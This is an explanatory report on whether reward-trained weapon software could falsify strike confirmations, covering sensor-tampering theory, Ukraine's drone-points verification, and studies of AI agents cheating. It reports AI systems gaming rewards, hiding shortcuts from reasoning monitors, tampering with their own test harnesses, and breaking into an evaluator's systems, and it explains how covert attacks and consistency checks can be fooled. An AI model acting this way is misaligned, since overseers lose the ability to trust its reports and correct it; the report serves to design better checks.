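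When three channels all measure the miss distance, d is 3, so an overseer can detect two corruptions but correct only one, which matches the table. If a weapon controlled two channels, the overseer would need five direct measurements of the miss distance to recover the true value, three of them outside the weapon's control.

An honest majority of sensors is not always enough to determine the true state. Mishra and colleagues give an example with five sensors, two of them corrupted, in which any two honest sensors would determine the state but one alone might not. Two possible states can then differ in only four sensors' readings. If two of those four match one state and two match the other, the result is a tie, and the fifth sensor, though honest, does not break it because it reads the same in both states.

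This weakness is more severe in strike feeds. If only the overhead image depends on whether the warhead exploded, d is 1 for that question, and comparing the channels can't detect even one corruption. The other two channels don't help even if they are honest, because detection depends on how many honest channels bear on the particular question. A weapon might therefore need to control or influence only one channel.

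When measurements are noisy, detecting tampering also takes time. Mishra and colleagues test every group of sensors that could be free of tampering, looking for one whose readings stay consistent over a long period. In a simulation, they attacked two of five sensors and tested all ten possible groups of three. Only the group without an attacked sensor passed. Their guarantee requires a long enough series of readings, but a strike happens once, the seeker supplies a few seconds of pictures, and there may be only one overhead image.

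A detailed record from each channel may help an overseer less than expected. Ren and colleagues show that, for a constant quantity, a method that uses only each sensor's average reading can do at least as well against the worst attack as one that uses every reading. If the sensors are equally precise, the best method is a trimmed mean, which discards the q highest and q lowest averages. With three channels and q set to 1, this leaves only the middle one, which is 20 meters if the weapon altered one channel and 5 meters if it altered two.

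The designer must choose q in advance. Ren and colleagues suggest treating it as the level of resilience the designer is willing to provide, and they assume that the same sensors stay corrupted throughout. They also note that older statistical methods for handling bad data assume unrelated errors, whereas corrupted sensors may cooperate. For a weapon, q should therefore be at least the number of channels that one piece of software can alter. Treating each channel as a separate risk would greatly understate the chance that the weapon controls two of them.

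### Keeping every possible answer

When an overseer can't recover the truth, a safer course is to keep every answer that the evidence allows. Niazi, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors*, developed a method that does this in four steps:

1. Predict the range of possible states from the previous estimate and the known behavior of the system.
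2. For each sensor, keep the part of that range that fits its reading, allowing for the largest possible error.
3. For each group of sensors that could be entirely honest, keep only the states that fit every member.
4. Report all the states that remain for at least one group.

At least one of the groups is uncorrupted, so the states that fit its readings include the true one, and the combined answer must include it too. This holds even if all but one of the sensors are corrupted, as long as whichever sensor remains could determine the state by itself.

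In one example from Niazi and colleagues, the true value is 4, and an attacker has shifted two of three sensors. The method reports that the value lies either between −6.12 and −5.90 or between 3.83 and 4.03. The second range contains the true value, but the output doesn't indicate which range is correct. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but argue that two small ranges are still useful for checking whether a system could have entered an unsafe state.

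For the strike with readings of 5, 5 and 20 meters, suppose honest precise channels are never wrong by more than 6 meters. The method would report a miss of either 0 to 11 meters or 14 to 26 meters. If a hit means landing within 11 meters, the strike stays unconfirmed. The overseer doesn't learn whether the strike hit, but avoids a false confirmation. Because the ranges don't overlap, at least one channel must also be wrong by more than 6 meters.

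Allowing for a corrupted majority means the method confirms fewer real hits. An overseer who allows for two corrupted channels out of three must treat as possible any range that a single channel supports, even when nobody has tampered. One untampered image that misses the damage because of cloud or rubble can then leave a successful strike unconfirmed. Untampered channels often disagree, so many real hits could go unconfirmed.

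If the uncorrupted channel is coarse, the method's range contains the true miss distance but excludes very little. A channel with a standard error of 15 meters might be wrong by as much as 45, so a reading of 20 fits any miss from 0 to 65 meters. If all three channels are corrupted, the method reports only 0 to 11 meters, and that range is no longer guaranteed to contain the true distance. The guarantee also fails if the real errors exceed the stated limits, which smoke could cause without any tampering.

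The possibilities can also multiply over time. Niazi and colleagues write that the calculation grows exponentially in the worst case, although merging overlapping ranges reduces it. A planner who kept both outcomes for each of ten doubtful strikes would have 1,024 combinations to consider.

### When the same software steers and reports

Attacks on sensors usually don't tamper with the system itself. A weapon could alter both its course and the readings, because it steers itself and supplies much of the evidence about where it went. Engineers call it a covert attack when one party secretly changes both the commands to a system and the readings that come back. The changed readings cancel out the visible effect of the changed commands, so the operators see exactly what they would have seen if the system had followed their commands. *Application of the unified control and detection framework*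 (2021) credits the idea to work that Roy Smith published in 2015.

Instead of comparing channels, operators can feed their commands into a model of the system and check whether the readings match its predictions. A covert attack passes this check because its false readings match the commands that the operators gave. According to *Application of the unified control and detection framework*, detectors that work this way cannot find such an attack.

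*An Online Approach to Cyberattack Detection and Localization in Smart Grid* (2021) reports that earlier work proved covert attacks undetectable when the system is linear and the attacker has access to every sensor and knows exactly how the system behaves. In a linear system, the effects of separate commands add up. The proof doesn't directly cover a missile, because its flight is only approximately linear.

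An attacker does not always need to control every sensor to hide tampering. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a simulation of a fighter aircraft's flight control system in which the attacker altered one command channel and one measurement channel. The measurements stayed close to zero while the aircraft's true state became unstable. The attacker did not alter the other sensors, but their readings did not reflect the changed commands.

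An outside attacker has to learn how the system behaves, but a weapon's guidance software already contains a model of the weapon's flight because it needs one to steer. If training favored false reports, the software would start with much of the knowledge that a very capable attacker is assumed to have in the theory. This is an inference from the theory, and no weapon is publicly known to have done anything similar.

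The cancellation affects only the readings. If the weapon explodes in the wrong place, the crater will be there, and an unaltered overhead image of the intended target would show an intact building. The value of that image depends on whether the weapon influenced what it shows.

### Influence without control

A weapon can't alter the pixels in a satellite image, but it can influence which place the image shows if the satellite's operators aim the camera at the impact point the weapon reported. This could happen by accident. A missile with a faulty position estimate would report the wrong coordinates, and the satellite would take an authentic picture of the wrong place. If earlier strikes had damaged that area, the picture would seem to support the missile's report.

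No published study measures this effect for overhead imagery. Niazi and colleagues describe a similar path in their method. An attacker can't directly change the prediction in the first step, but the prediction starts from the previous estimate, which may already reflect false readings.

The loss of evidence is easy to calculate for the earlier example of warheads that sometimes fail to explode. An overhead image showing apparent damage raised the chance that the warhead had exploded from 95 to 99.4 percent, because such damage appeared after only 10 percent of failures.

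If the weapon's influence on the image makes apparent damage show up after half of the failures, seeing damage raises the chance of an explosion to only 97.2 percent. An overseer who still uses the old figures would put the chance of failure at 0.6 percent, when it is 2.8 percent. If apparent damage were as common after failures as after explosions, the image would leave the chance of an explosion at the original 95 percent.

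A weapon that chooses when to attack also affects whether the next satellite pass comes before the smoke clears or after the enemy has made repairs. Software that chooses targets and aim points as well has more influence, because some failures are much harder to see than others. If training rewarded confirmed hits, the software could come to favor targets where a failed strike usually looks like a hit in the images. Every image would be genuine, but the strikes the overseer saw would no longer be a fair sample.

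The 2q condition has no category for a channel that a weapon influences but doesn't control. A corrupted sensor may report anything, whereas an influenced camera can show only what is in front of it. Counting an influenced channel as uncorrupted is still risky, because its errors may occur in the same strikes as the weapon's false reports. If an overseer counts it as corrupted, q would be 3 for the three main channels, and no method that compares only those channels could guarantee even that tampering will be detected.

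### When checks are scarce

A military with limited satellite passes can't check every report independently. In *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026), Anand and Pappas measured what a false reporter can do under such limits. They simulated four robots that survey a 36-cell grid and pool their readings in a shared map. Each robot can take 14 measurements: nine to cover its share of the grid and five to check cells that other robots have reported. One robot is compromised and may record false values.

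When two readings of a cell differ by more than a set limit, the team raises an alarm and drops the cell from the map. Two untampered readings differ by more than that limit 5 percent of the time. A second alarm is based on the sum of smaller differences. The simulation resembles a residual test with two channels, except that obtaining the second channel uses up a measurement.

Anand and Pappas proved a limit on how much error a compromised robot can add while causing only a given number of extra alarms. At the checking rates in their experiments, the limit for cells that nobody else has measured yet is approximately:

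hidden error = extra alarms × range of possible values × (1 − c) ÷ (0.95 × c)

The lowest chance that another robot will check a report is c. If c is 0.35, each extra alarm allows hidden error of about twice the full range of values. Doubling c to 0.70 reduces this to less than half the range. As c approaches zero, the allowed error grows without bound, because a false report that no other robot checks causes no alarm.

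The experiments supported this. Robots that followed a fixed checking rule checked about 37 percent of the compromised robot's reports, while robots run by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, checked about 60 to 70 percent. When the attack was designed to cause at most two extra alarms, the total hidden error was 278 with the fixed rule and 99 with the language models. A single reading can be wrong by at most 100. Given the number of alarms the attacks actually caused, the error exceeded the limit in only one setting, by much less than the margin of error. Each setting had only ten runs.

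The language models checked more, but unpredictably. Under the same instructions, a robot made between 1 and 13 checks per run. The models also failed to use the obvious clue that many of the false values lay at the extreme ends of the possible range. The robots checked 68 percent of those values and 62 percent of honest reports, a difference small enough to be chance. A larger model might do better. An overseer who uses a language model to decide which strikes to review would need to measure how often it checks and what it chooses to check.

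For strikes, c is the chance that someone obtains evidence of the outcome from a source that does not depend on the weapon. That chance is high for a building in open view under clear skies. It may be close to zero for a bunker under a mountain, or for any target in a region where satellite companies are withholding pictures. An average checking rate for a whole campaign would hide this difference. Three of the robot team's four members were also honest, an advantage that a strike feed may lack.

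### How far physics limits a false report

False readings still have to be physically possible. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* measures how much this restricts an attacker. It uses data from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne and a digital twin, a computer model of the city that is continually updated with the latest counts. The counters cover about 1 percent of the street segments, and the model estimates the rest with the help of a conservation law: people who walk into a junction must also leave it, apart from those who use a nearby door or station.

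The researchers simulated an attacker who knew everything about the model and its alarm. The attacker tried to make the model's picture of the city as wrong as possible without setting off the alarm. The figures below give the share of pedestrian traffic that the model put in the wrong place.

| Counters under the attacker's control | Without the conservation law | With the conservation law | Reduction |
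|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 58 | 9.4% | 4.3% | 54% |
| 20 of 58 | 62.8% | About 51% | 19% |

An attacker who controls one counter can rarely invent a pattern of movement that obeys the law and differs much from the real one. An attacker who controls a third of the counters can invent a consistent flow of people across a whole area. The study did not test control of a majority. It also used only one attack method, and a better one could do more damage than these figures show.

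The benefit came from using the correct physical law. When the researchers replaced the street network with links between nearby places, the reduction with five compromised counters fell from 39 to 9 percent. With the conservation law, the model took a median of 64 hours to detect the strongest attack on five counters, but without it the typical attack went undetected for the full week of the test.

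The study also illustrates the 2q condition. The researchers tested an older method that guarantees recovery when fewer than half of the sensors are corrupted and the rest can determine the state. Only five of the 58 counters were corrupted, but the uncorrupted ones covered too little of the city to determine where everyone was walking. Against the strongest attack, the older method scored 0.15 out of a perfect 1, while the model with the conservation law scored 0.57.

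Physics also limits which strike reports can be true. A missile can't arrive sooner than its speed allows, and an explosion has to release heat and shake the ground. These limits could expose a report of an impossible flight, but they would do little to distinguish a 5-meter miss from a 20-meter one, since both are possible and follow from nearly the same flight. They are more useful for checking whether the warhead exploded, though only if a sensor outside the weapon recorded the heat, the shock or the crater.

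### What learned detectors lose

Learned tampering detectors can work even when the channels agree, but they rely partly on the hope that only real success gives all the measurements a single cause. That hope is weaker when the weapon writes both the seeker's estimate and the hit report, because its software's verdict is then a single cause of both, whether or not the strike succeeded.

The predictor might then compute "the software will report success" once and use it for both channels. It could do the same on trusted strikes, where the report happens to be true. A detector that looks for a shared step would find the same one in a false confirmation as in a trusted strike, and only the predicted overhead image would still need a separate explanation. This follows from the reasoning behind the benchmark, but nobody has tested it.

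The predictor may also lack the facts it needs, because some of its inputs would be commands and readings that the weapon itself recorded. If all its inputs were the same in an honest strike and a covert one, its computations would be the same too, and no probe could tell the two cases apart, however well trained.

The published scores also come from fakes that were not adapted to evade detection, since the benchmark by Roger and colleagues did not reward evasion.

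In their robot experiments, Anand and Pappas told a language model to play the compromised robot and stay within a given number of alarms. It caused 10 to 12 extra alarms per run regardless of the limit. An attack program designed around the alarms did comparable damage with at most 1.4 extra alarms. A detector tested only against the language model would have seemed much more protective than it was.

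Training can create the same pressure by accident. If a detector's verdict counts toward a weapon's score, the score rewards both real hits and false hits that the detector misses. Repeated training would then make undetected false hits more common. Developers could cause a similar effect without using the verdict in the score if they kept only the software versions that the detector didn't flag.

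*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a related effect in one of Google's language models. During a training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

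Anyone who had judged that training run by the written reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. The result concerns text, so it doesn't show whether training would also remove signs of tampering from the internal numbers that a probe reads. A weapon's hit report is more like the written reasoning, because the software that earns the score also writes the report.

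## What happens in practice when confirmed results earn rewards?

Ukraine's drone crews have earned rewards for confirmed hits since August 2024. Their conduct shows how well a confirmation feed works in a real war when the people who supply the evidence also gain from it, but because the crews are human, it can't show what a weapon's software would learn. Experiments with AI agents are a closer comparison to that software because training with rewards shaped the agents' behavior, though their tasks involve files and programs instead of weapons.

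### How a hit becomes points

Under the Army of Drones Bonus program, or ePoints, a Ukrainian unit earns points for each Russian soldier it kills or seriously wounds and each piece of equipment it damages or destroys. The unit spends these points on drones and other equipment in a government online market. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, a destroyed tank earned 40 points in 2025, a damaged one 20, and a destroyed multiple rocket launcher up to 50.

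The unit uploads its evidence to DELTA, the battlefield management system. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos and describes one such pair. The first video came from the attack drone's camera and cut out as the drone reached a Russian soldier. The second came from a surveillance drone and showed the soldier lying motionless. In a missile strike, the first video corresponds to the seeker feed, which also ends at impact, and the second to the overhead imagery.

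Analysts in Kyiv then watch the footage, decide whether it shows a hit or a destroyed target, and award the points. According to UNITED24 Media, Brave1, the government program that also runs the market, took over verifying hits in 2025.

*Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, or roughly 8,300 a day. The totals cover soldiers, vehicles, weapons, shelters and enemy drones shot down, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. A hit means the drone struck its target, which may have survived. Some of the increase may come from better filming and reporting, because the totals include only hits that units recorded and analysts accepted.

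### Who controls the two videos?

A drone pilot quoted by Shevko (2025) in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* says his crew has to submit the attack drone's footage of its approach and zoomed-in footage of the same strike from a second drone. Either the same unit or a partner unit may fly the second drone.

Two videos from one unit are still better evidence than a seeker's picture and a hit report that repeats it. The second camera records the scene separately, from another angle and after the impact, so it can reveal an honest mistake. It gives much less protection against a unit that wants to mislead the analysts, because that unit controls both channels and decides where the second drone points and which clips to upload.

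A partner unit is only somewhat more independent, because units that fight side by side may trade favors. Shevko describes two commanders who each insisted that the other take credit for a contested vehicle. Reconnaissance units also earn points, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine ranks its drone units on how deep they see* describes these as a reward for finding valuable targets far behind the front, not for confirming strikes.

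The analysts may have other evidence. DELTA carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and since early 2026 it has recorded how units use their drones on each mission. It is unclear how often anyone compares a claim with this material. dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted* reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said an audit body at command posts checks claims before they go to the central verification system. Pilots sometimes have to fly another reconnaissance mission to prove a hit. These auditors belong to the same armed forces as the crews, but they don't have to rely on the clips a crew chose.

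### Authentic footage of an unearned hit

A soldier who identified himself as Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. He also said that some units deliberately attacked Russian vehicles that were already disabled, to earn more points. This is only one soldier's account, and others who spoke to the BBC liked the program. But Shevko's article also describes the dispute over credit. The pilot in it explains that artillery, mortars and several drones may all engage one target.

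Suppose one crew disables a tank on Monday and another crew hits the wreck on Tuesday. The first video from Tuesday shows the tank filling the frame, and the second shows an explosion and a burned-out vehicle. Both videos are authentic and agree about the place, time and type of vehicle, so a residual test would find no disagreement.

A learned tampering detector would find no tampering either. If success means that the drone hit the tank, Tuesday's strike is a real positive and the detector should accept it. If success means that the strike disabled a working tank, it is a fake positive, but nobody altered a measurement to produce it. Recognizing this requires knowing the tank's condition on Monday evening, which neither video shows. A detector that also received Monday's records might catch the problem, but so could an ordinary search for earlier hits at the same location.

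Claiming another unit's hit creates a similar difficulty. The target, the explosion and the damage are real, and only the name of the unit responsible is false. Checking the two videos against each other can't correct that, so an analyst has to compare the claim with other units' claims.

A weapon could earn an undeserved score in the same way without interfering with any sensor. If training rewarded confirmed hits on vehicles, the software might come to favor stationary ones, including wrecks, because they are easier to hit and film. This is an inference from what the crews reportedly did, and nobody has published a test of it.

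### How many accepted claims are false?

No independent estimate of the fraud rate appears to be public. The most detailed account of false claims is *Destruction rating*, by the Ukrainian journalist Yurii Butusov. In December 2024, one brigade reported more destroyed targets than any other unit in its area, and more than some of the country's best-known drone units. Neighboring units that knew the situation doubted the result, though they also had an interest in challenging it because the ranking affected who received additional drones.

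Butusov found that the brigade had performed very well but that the database contained several errors. It had counted one Russian soldier several times. It listed two assault groups of four soldiers each as killed, although the video showed otherwise, and an armored vehicle as destroyed when nothing had hit it. Officials deducted 300 points, equivalent to seven or eight tanks at the 2025 rate, and the brigade's ranking changed slightly.

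Butusov describes these as errors and doesn't accuse the brigade of fraud. The brigade's own video contradicted its claim about the assault groups, so a careful reviewer could have rejected the claim. But supervision in Kyiv had weakened that month because responsibility for distributing drones was changing hands. Entering the same soldier more than once is a different kind of error, since each entry could have looked valid on its own.

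After the investigation, the verification team let units check their neighbors' reports. Neighbors have useful knowledge and a reason to look for errors, but Butusov warns that seeing each other's results also makes units compete for targets. Shevko reports that some units already withhold intelligence from their neighbors. A Ukrainian colonel quoted in the same article blames a minority of selfish commanders and says most units cooperate.

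Brovdi gave a more recent figure in an interview that Ukrainska Pravda published on May 14, 2026 (the date comes from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews*). As dev.ua quotes him, the verification system rejected 40 percent of the targets that some units submitted in April. That isn't a fraud rate, because the rejected claims could include real hits that lacked a second video as well as inventions and duplicates. Brovdi was also describing the units with the most rejections. More importantly, we can't tell from the number of rejected claims how many false ones the analysts accepted.

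There is no evidence for a video's claim that soldiers uploaded old or AI-generated strike footage to DELTA. Russian Telegram channels and automated X accounts circulated the video as the work of Ukrainian journalists, but it named no authors or news organization. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* identified it as Russian propaganda. The story first appeared on a Telegram channel that impersonated a Ukrainian brigade, and detection software estimated a 99.3 percent chance that the narrator's voice was AI-generated. Ukrinform also found no sign of the website that supposedly sold the fake footage.

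Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency and has an interest in defending the program, but other people can check most of its reasons. Those reasons show that the video is not credible evidence of fraud, though they don't rule out that a unit has uploaded a fake at some point.

### The incentive to hit what a camera can see

The points affect which targets crews attack, as the government intends. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the program as digital minister, told the BBC that changing the point values visibly changes motivation. Shevko writes that an infantryman was initially worth only 3 points, so some crews chased armored vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. Commanders noticed, and the value rose in steps to 12.

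The requirement for video creates a less obvious bias against results that are hard to confirm. Brovdi estimates that about 20 percent of hits remain unconfirmed. For example, if a drone destroys a building with soldiers inside, cameras may be unable to show that they died. Another pilot told Shevko that missions 10 to 15 kilometers behind Russian lines don't count when nobody can confirm the result.

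Suppose a crew can confirm nine in ten hits on soldiers in the open but only two in ten on soldiers inside buildings. If each confirmed hit earns 12 points, a hit in the open earns 10.8 points on average and a hit on soldiers inside a building earns 2.4. The crew would then have a strong reason to prefer soldiers in the open, even if both kinds of hit had the same military value and every accepted claim were true.

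Averre reports that models are already being trained to recognize targets using an archive of about five million annotated battlefield images, most of them from DELTA. Recognizing targets is different from learning which strikes earn points. But if developers used the record of confirmed hits to score a weapon's choices, its software could learn the same preference for targets that are easy to film.

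### Russian videos of captured towns

Russian sources have gone further and altered the evidence itself. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research institute in Washington, counted at least 35 suspected cases between June and August 2026. In ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), the typical video shows a real Ukrainian settlement to which someone has added Russian soldiers with flags to suggest that Russia has captured it. Commercial detection software judged with high confidence that AI had altered at least 10 of the videos. ISW thinks the true number is probably higher, because the software misses some alterations that a trained observer can see.

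ISW suggests that some units may have wanted to convince their superiors that they had met the Kremlin's deadlines, while others may have been trying to make exaggerated claims more credible to the public. ISW attributes the practice to several military bloggers and some units, not to a standard policy of the Russian army.

A Russian source cited by ISW claimed in July that a Russian general had dismissed a regiment's commander and one of its battalion commanders after the unit published altered footage of a village it had supposedly seized. If the aim was to impress superiors, pressure from above can encourage false reports even when the same superiors punish them.

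Analysts often geolocate footage by matching its buildings and roads with maps or satellite images. These videos pass that check because the settlement is real, even though other parts of the image are false. Soldiers of impossible size and a flag that seemed to melt into a roof revealed that some of the videos were fake.

An earlier version of the tactic required no alteration. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers have slipped into places Russia didn't control and raised flags for the camera. The soldier, the flag and the location in these videos are real, but the claim that Russia holds the settlement is false. As with the disabled tank, the problem is what people infer from the footage, and a detector of altered images would find nothing.

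These videos concern control of territory, not the result of a strike, and people chose to make them. They are evidence that pressure to report success can lead people to fake the proof, but they don't show how often a weapon trained on confirmed hits would do so.

### AI agents with an opportunity to cheat

Evidence about software comes from language-model agents, which can use tools and run programs. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine of these agents would cheat when honest work was difficult. Most of the researchers were at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

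Each task has an assignment that calls for honest work, a clue that leads to a shortcut, and a defined action that counts as cheating. In one, the agent competes in a tournament to work out a photograph's location from what the photograph shows. The photograph's metadata points to a file of coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but reading the file to get the answer is cheating. Other tasks include writing a story for a job interview and finding a fix for faulty software.

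Phan and colleagues used ten equally weighted categories. In nine, the score is the percentage of attempts or tasks in which the agent tried to cheat. The tenth measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates toward what the user believes or would like to hear. The table shows the overall score and the scores for three categories, in percent.

| Agent | Overall | Image tasks | Client documents | Software repair |
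|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 57 | 45 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 70 | 100 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 55 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 93 | 94 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 100 | 55 | 15 |

Good behavior in one category was a poor predictor of behavior in another. GPT-6 Sol never cheated at software repair but always cheated when preparing documents for clients. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest overall score, cheated in 62 percent of attempts at mathematical research.

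These percentages don't describe ordinary work, partly because several of the tasks could not be completed honestly. The photograph task accepted only random coordinates unrelated to where the picture was taken. The checker in a jigsaw task rejected the correct number of pieces, and every valid entry in a drawing competition stayed in sixth place. Phan and colleagues tried to make success look possible, so the agents kept getting bad results while a shortcut was available. A weapon would be in a similar situation if it attacked targets whose destruction no camera could confirm.

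Small changes in wording also had large effects. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions lowered GPT-6 Astra's overall score from 47 to 3 percent, but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75 to 59 percent. A reminder to do its own work slightly raised Gemini's score. Software that only steers a missile doesn't read instructions in words, so its developers could not rely on such a reminder.

An agent's stated intentions were not reliable evidence either. In one case, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein to show its abilities to a manager. It wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission because using it would misrepresent its own work, then opened the file in its next action. Agents that suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 75 percent of attempts, compared with 62 percent for the rest. This difference doesn't show that suspicion caused cheating, because an agent that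 had found the planted clue had both more reason to suspect a test and more opportunity to cheat.

Phan and colleagues report that earlier models found fewer of the clues and acted on fewer of those they found. Across four kinds of task, the published cheating rates average about 14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85 percent for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. For OpenAI's models, they average 56 percent for GPT-5 and about 61 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These figures support a large increase between the two Gemini models, but not a general rule that newer models cheat much more.

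The software used to run the agent also mattered. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42 percent of attempts, on average, with its developer's own software and in 97 percent with a general-purpose alternative. If weapon software were similarly sensitive to the software around it, a simulator test might reveal little about how it would behave once installed.

Most of the cheating involved looking up an answer rather than altering a measurement. A checker can be right to accept a copied answer as correct even though the agent didn't do the work, just as footage of a hit can be authentic even though the target was already a wreck. Phan and colleagues could identify the cheating because they had records of the agents' actions as well as their final answers, which would often not have been enough on their own.

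Agents have also gone to great lengths to get a score outside such benchmarks. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found that the OpenAI agents responsible seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

### Agents that change their own tests

In CheatBench, the researchers built the tests and the agents could only look for ways around them. Some newer agents can also rewrite the software that runs and tests them, called a harness. They repeatedly propose changes to the harness, test the new version and keep the versions that do well. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for changes that made a version appear better without making it more capable. In their opening example, two lines hidden among many harmless changes replace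 the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it.

Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to examine published records from five systems. Four of the systems modify their own harness, while the fifth, ScientistOne, changes only its working files and shared settings.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Total findings | Average findings still present in the final best agent |
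|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 145 | Not known |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 425 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 166 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 17 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 21 | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues counted a change as tampering, regardless of its purpose, if it broke one of seven requirements, such as keeping accurate records or running every required test. These figures are therefore not rates of deliberate deception, because they could include ordinary programming mistakes.

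The auditor also made mistakes. To measure them, Wang and colleagues had another model plant pairs of changes in real records, one harmful and one harmless, at the same place in the code. Luna found 75 percent of the harmful changes and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. If a round contained ten harmless changes and the errors were independent, Luna would flag at least one of them about 48 percent of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the planted harmless changes were meant to resemble tampering. Even so, a small error rate per change could account for many of the rounds with a finding.

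The persistence of the findings is more worrying than their number. In HyperAgents and DGM, the final best agent after 80 to 100 rounds still contained some changes from the first ten. A change that raises the recorded score can help a version survive, because the system uses that score to decide which versions to keep.

A missile in flight normally has no access to the program that scores its performance, so these results don't show that it could tamper in this way. The risk is more plausible during development, if a company lets AI agents improve a weapon's control software in a simulator and keeps the version with the best score. A poor version with a false score could then end up in the finished weapon. The seeker, datalink and overhead imagery might all work correctly, and the first sign of trouble could be that the weapon missed more often than expected from its tests.

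## What would keep a consistency check useful?

Comparing channels is useful only if at least one channel is untampered, precise and relevant to the question. Researchers have proposed several ways to secure such a channel, or to test the channels a military already has. Nobody has published a trial of these methods on target-confirmation feeds, so the evidence comes from radiation detectors, cars and simulated machines.

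### A channel outside the weapon's control

The most direct remedy is a channel that the weapon can neither write to nor direct. An overhead image qualifies if someone else decides where and when to take it. Planners could give the satellite or drone operators the planned aim point before launch, so that they don't rely on the weapon's report of its impact point to aim the camera. If controllers retarget the weapon in flight, they would have to send the new location to the camera operators themselves. At least one image should be taken after the weapon's last chance to attack, because otherwise the weapon's timing still affects what the camera records.

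The image also has to be precise enough to contradict the other channels. In the earlier example, the weapon's two channels put it 15 meters from where the image did, and this gap triggered an alarm only if the image's standard error was below about 4.7 meters. Several coarse images can replace a precise one if their errors are unrelated. Averaging 11 images, each with a standard error of 15 meters, would reduce the standard error to about 4.5 meters. But if smoke or a mistake in the map affected all 11, averaging would not remove the resulting error.

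An overseer should also record the weapon's report before the weapon's software receives the image or anything derived from it. Otherwise, the software could keep a false report close enough to the image to avoid an alarm. In the robot survey that Anand and Pappas simulated, the compromised robot could do this when it saw an honest reading of a cell before recording its own, as it sometimes did. Staying close to the honest reading also limited the damage, and Anand and Pappas proved that the extra error in such a cell would average at most about 6.6 on a scale of 100. A coarse strike image would allow much larger errors, since a false report could differ from it by about 46 meters without an alarm.

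Taking a separate image for each strike would use collection capacity. At the pace of the Iran campaign, it would mean 340 images a day, many of them of minor targets. The main objection is that even an image taken independently of the weapon can show an enemy decoy, which looks the same whoever aims the camera.

### Signed records of the raw data

Fusing sensor data can hide a disagreement between sensors or count one report twice. To prevent this, a military could store each channel's raw data separately, with a record of which sensor produced them and when. A residual test could then use the original readings, and software could recognize copies of a hit report by their common origin. Investigators who reached a site months later could compare what they found with the original pictures.

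Cryptography can protect these records from later changes. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, describe a simple method called a message authentication code. The sender uses a secret key shared with the receiver to calculate a short code from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If someone without the key has changed the message, the codes will almost certainly differ. A time stamp inside the message exposes an old message that someone has resent. A digital signature gives similar protection, but people can check it without the key that produces it.

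The software under suspicion must not have access to the signing key. If the guidance software can sign reports, its false reports will carry valid signatures. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, warn that any authorized party in a control system is also a potential adversary. They cite a former employee of an Australian sewage company who had the credentials to issue commands and used them to cause a series of faults. In a weapon, a separate chip in the seeker could sign each picture before the guidance software receives it.

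Even then, a signature protects data only after the sensor captures it. Weerakkody and colleagues point out that someone can falsify a temperature reading by heating the sensor, and encryption will not reveal the tampering. Similarly, a seeker that photographs a decoy or the wrong building produces a correctly signed picture.

Raw data also take time to send, and whatever a missile has not sent by impact is lost. The JASSM's seeker takes about 40 pictures of 65,536 pixels each, or 2.6 million bytes at one byte per pixel. For example, a hypothetical link carrying a million bits per second would need 21 seconds to send them. Compression would help, but the stored pictures would no longer be completely raw.

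### Random disturbances as a test

An overseer can also test a channel by causing a small change and checking whether the channel shows it. Mo and Sinopoli (2009), in *Secure control against replay attacks*, studied an attacker who records sensor readings and plays them back while interfering with the system, as intruders do with security video. According to Satchidanandan and Kumar, the Stuxnet worm did this at Iran's uranium enrichment facility in 2010. It recorded 21 seconds of readings before each attack, then repeated them in a loop while it made the centrifuges spin fast enough to tear themselves apart. Replayed readings are hard to detect because they were accurate when recorded.

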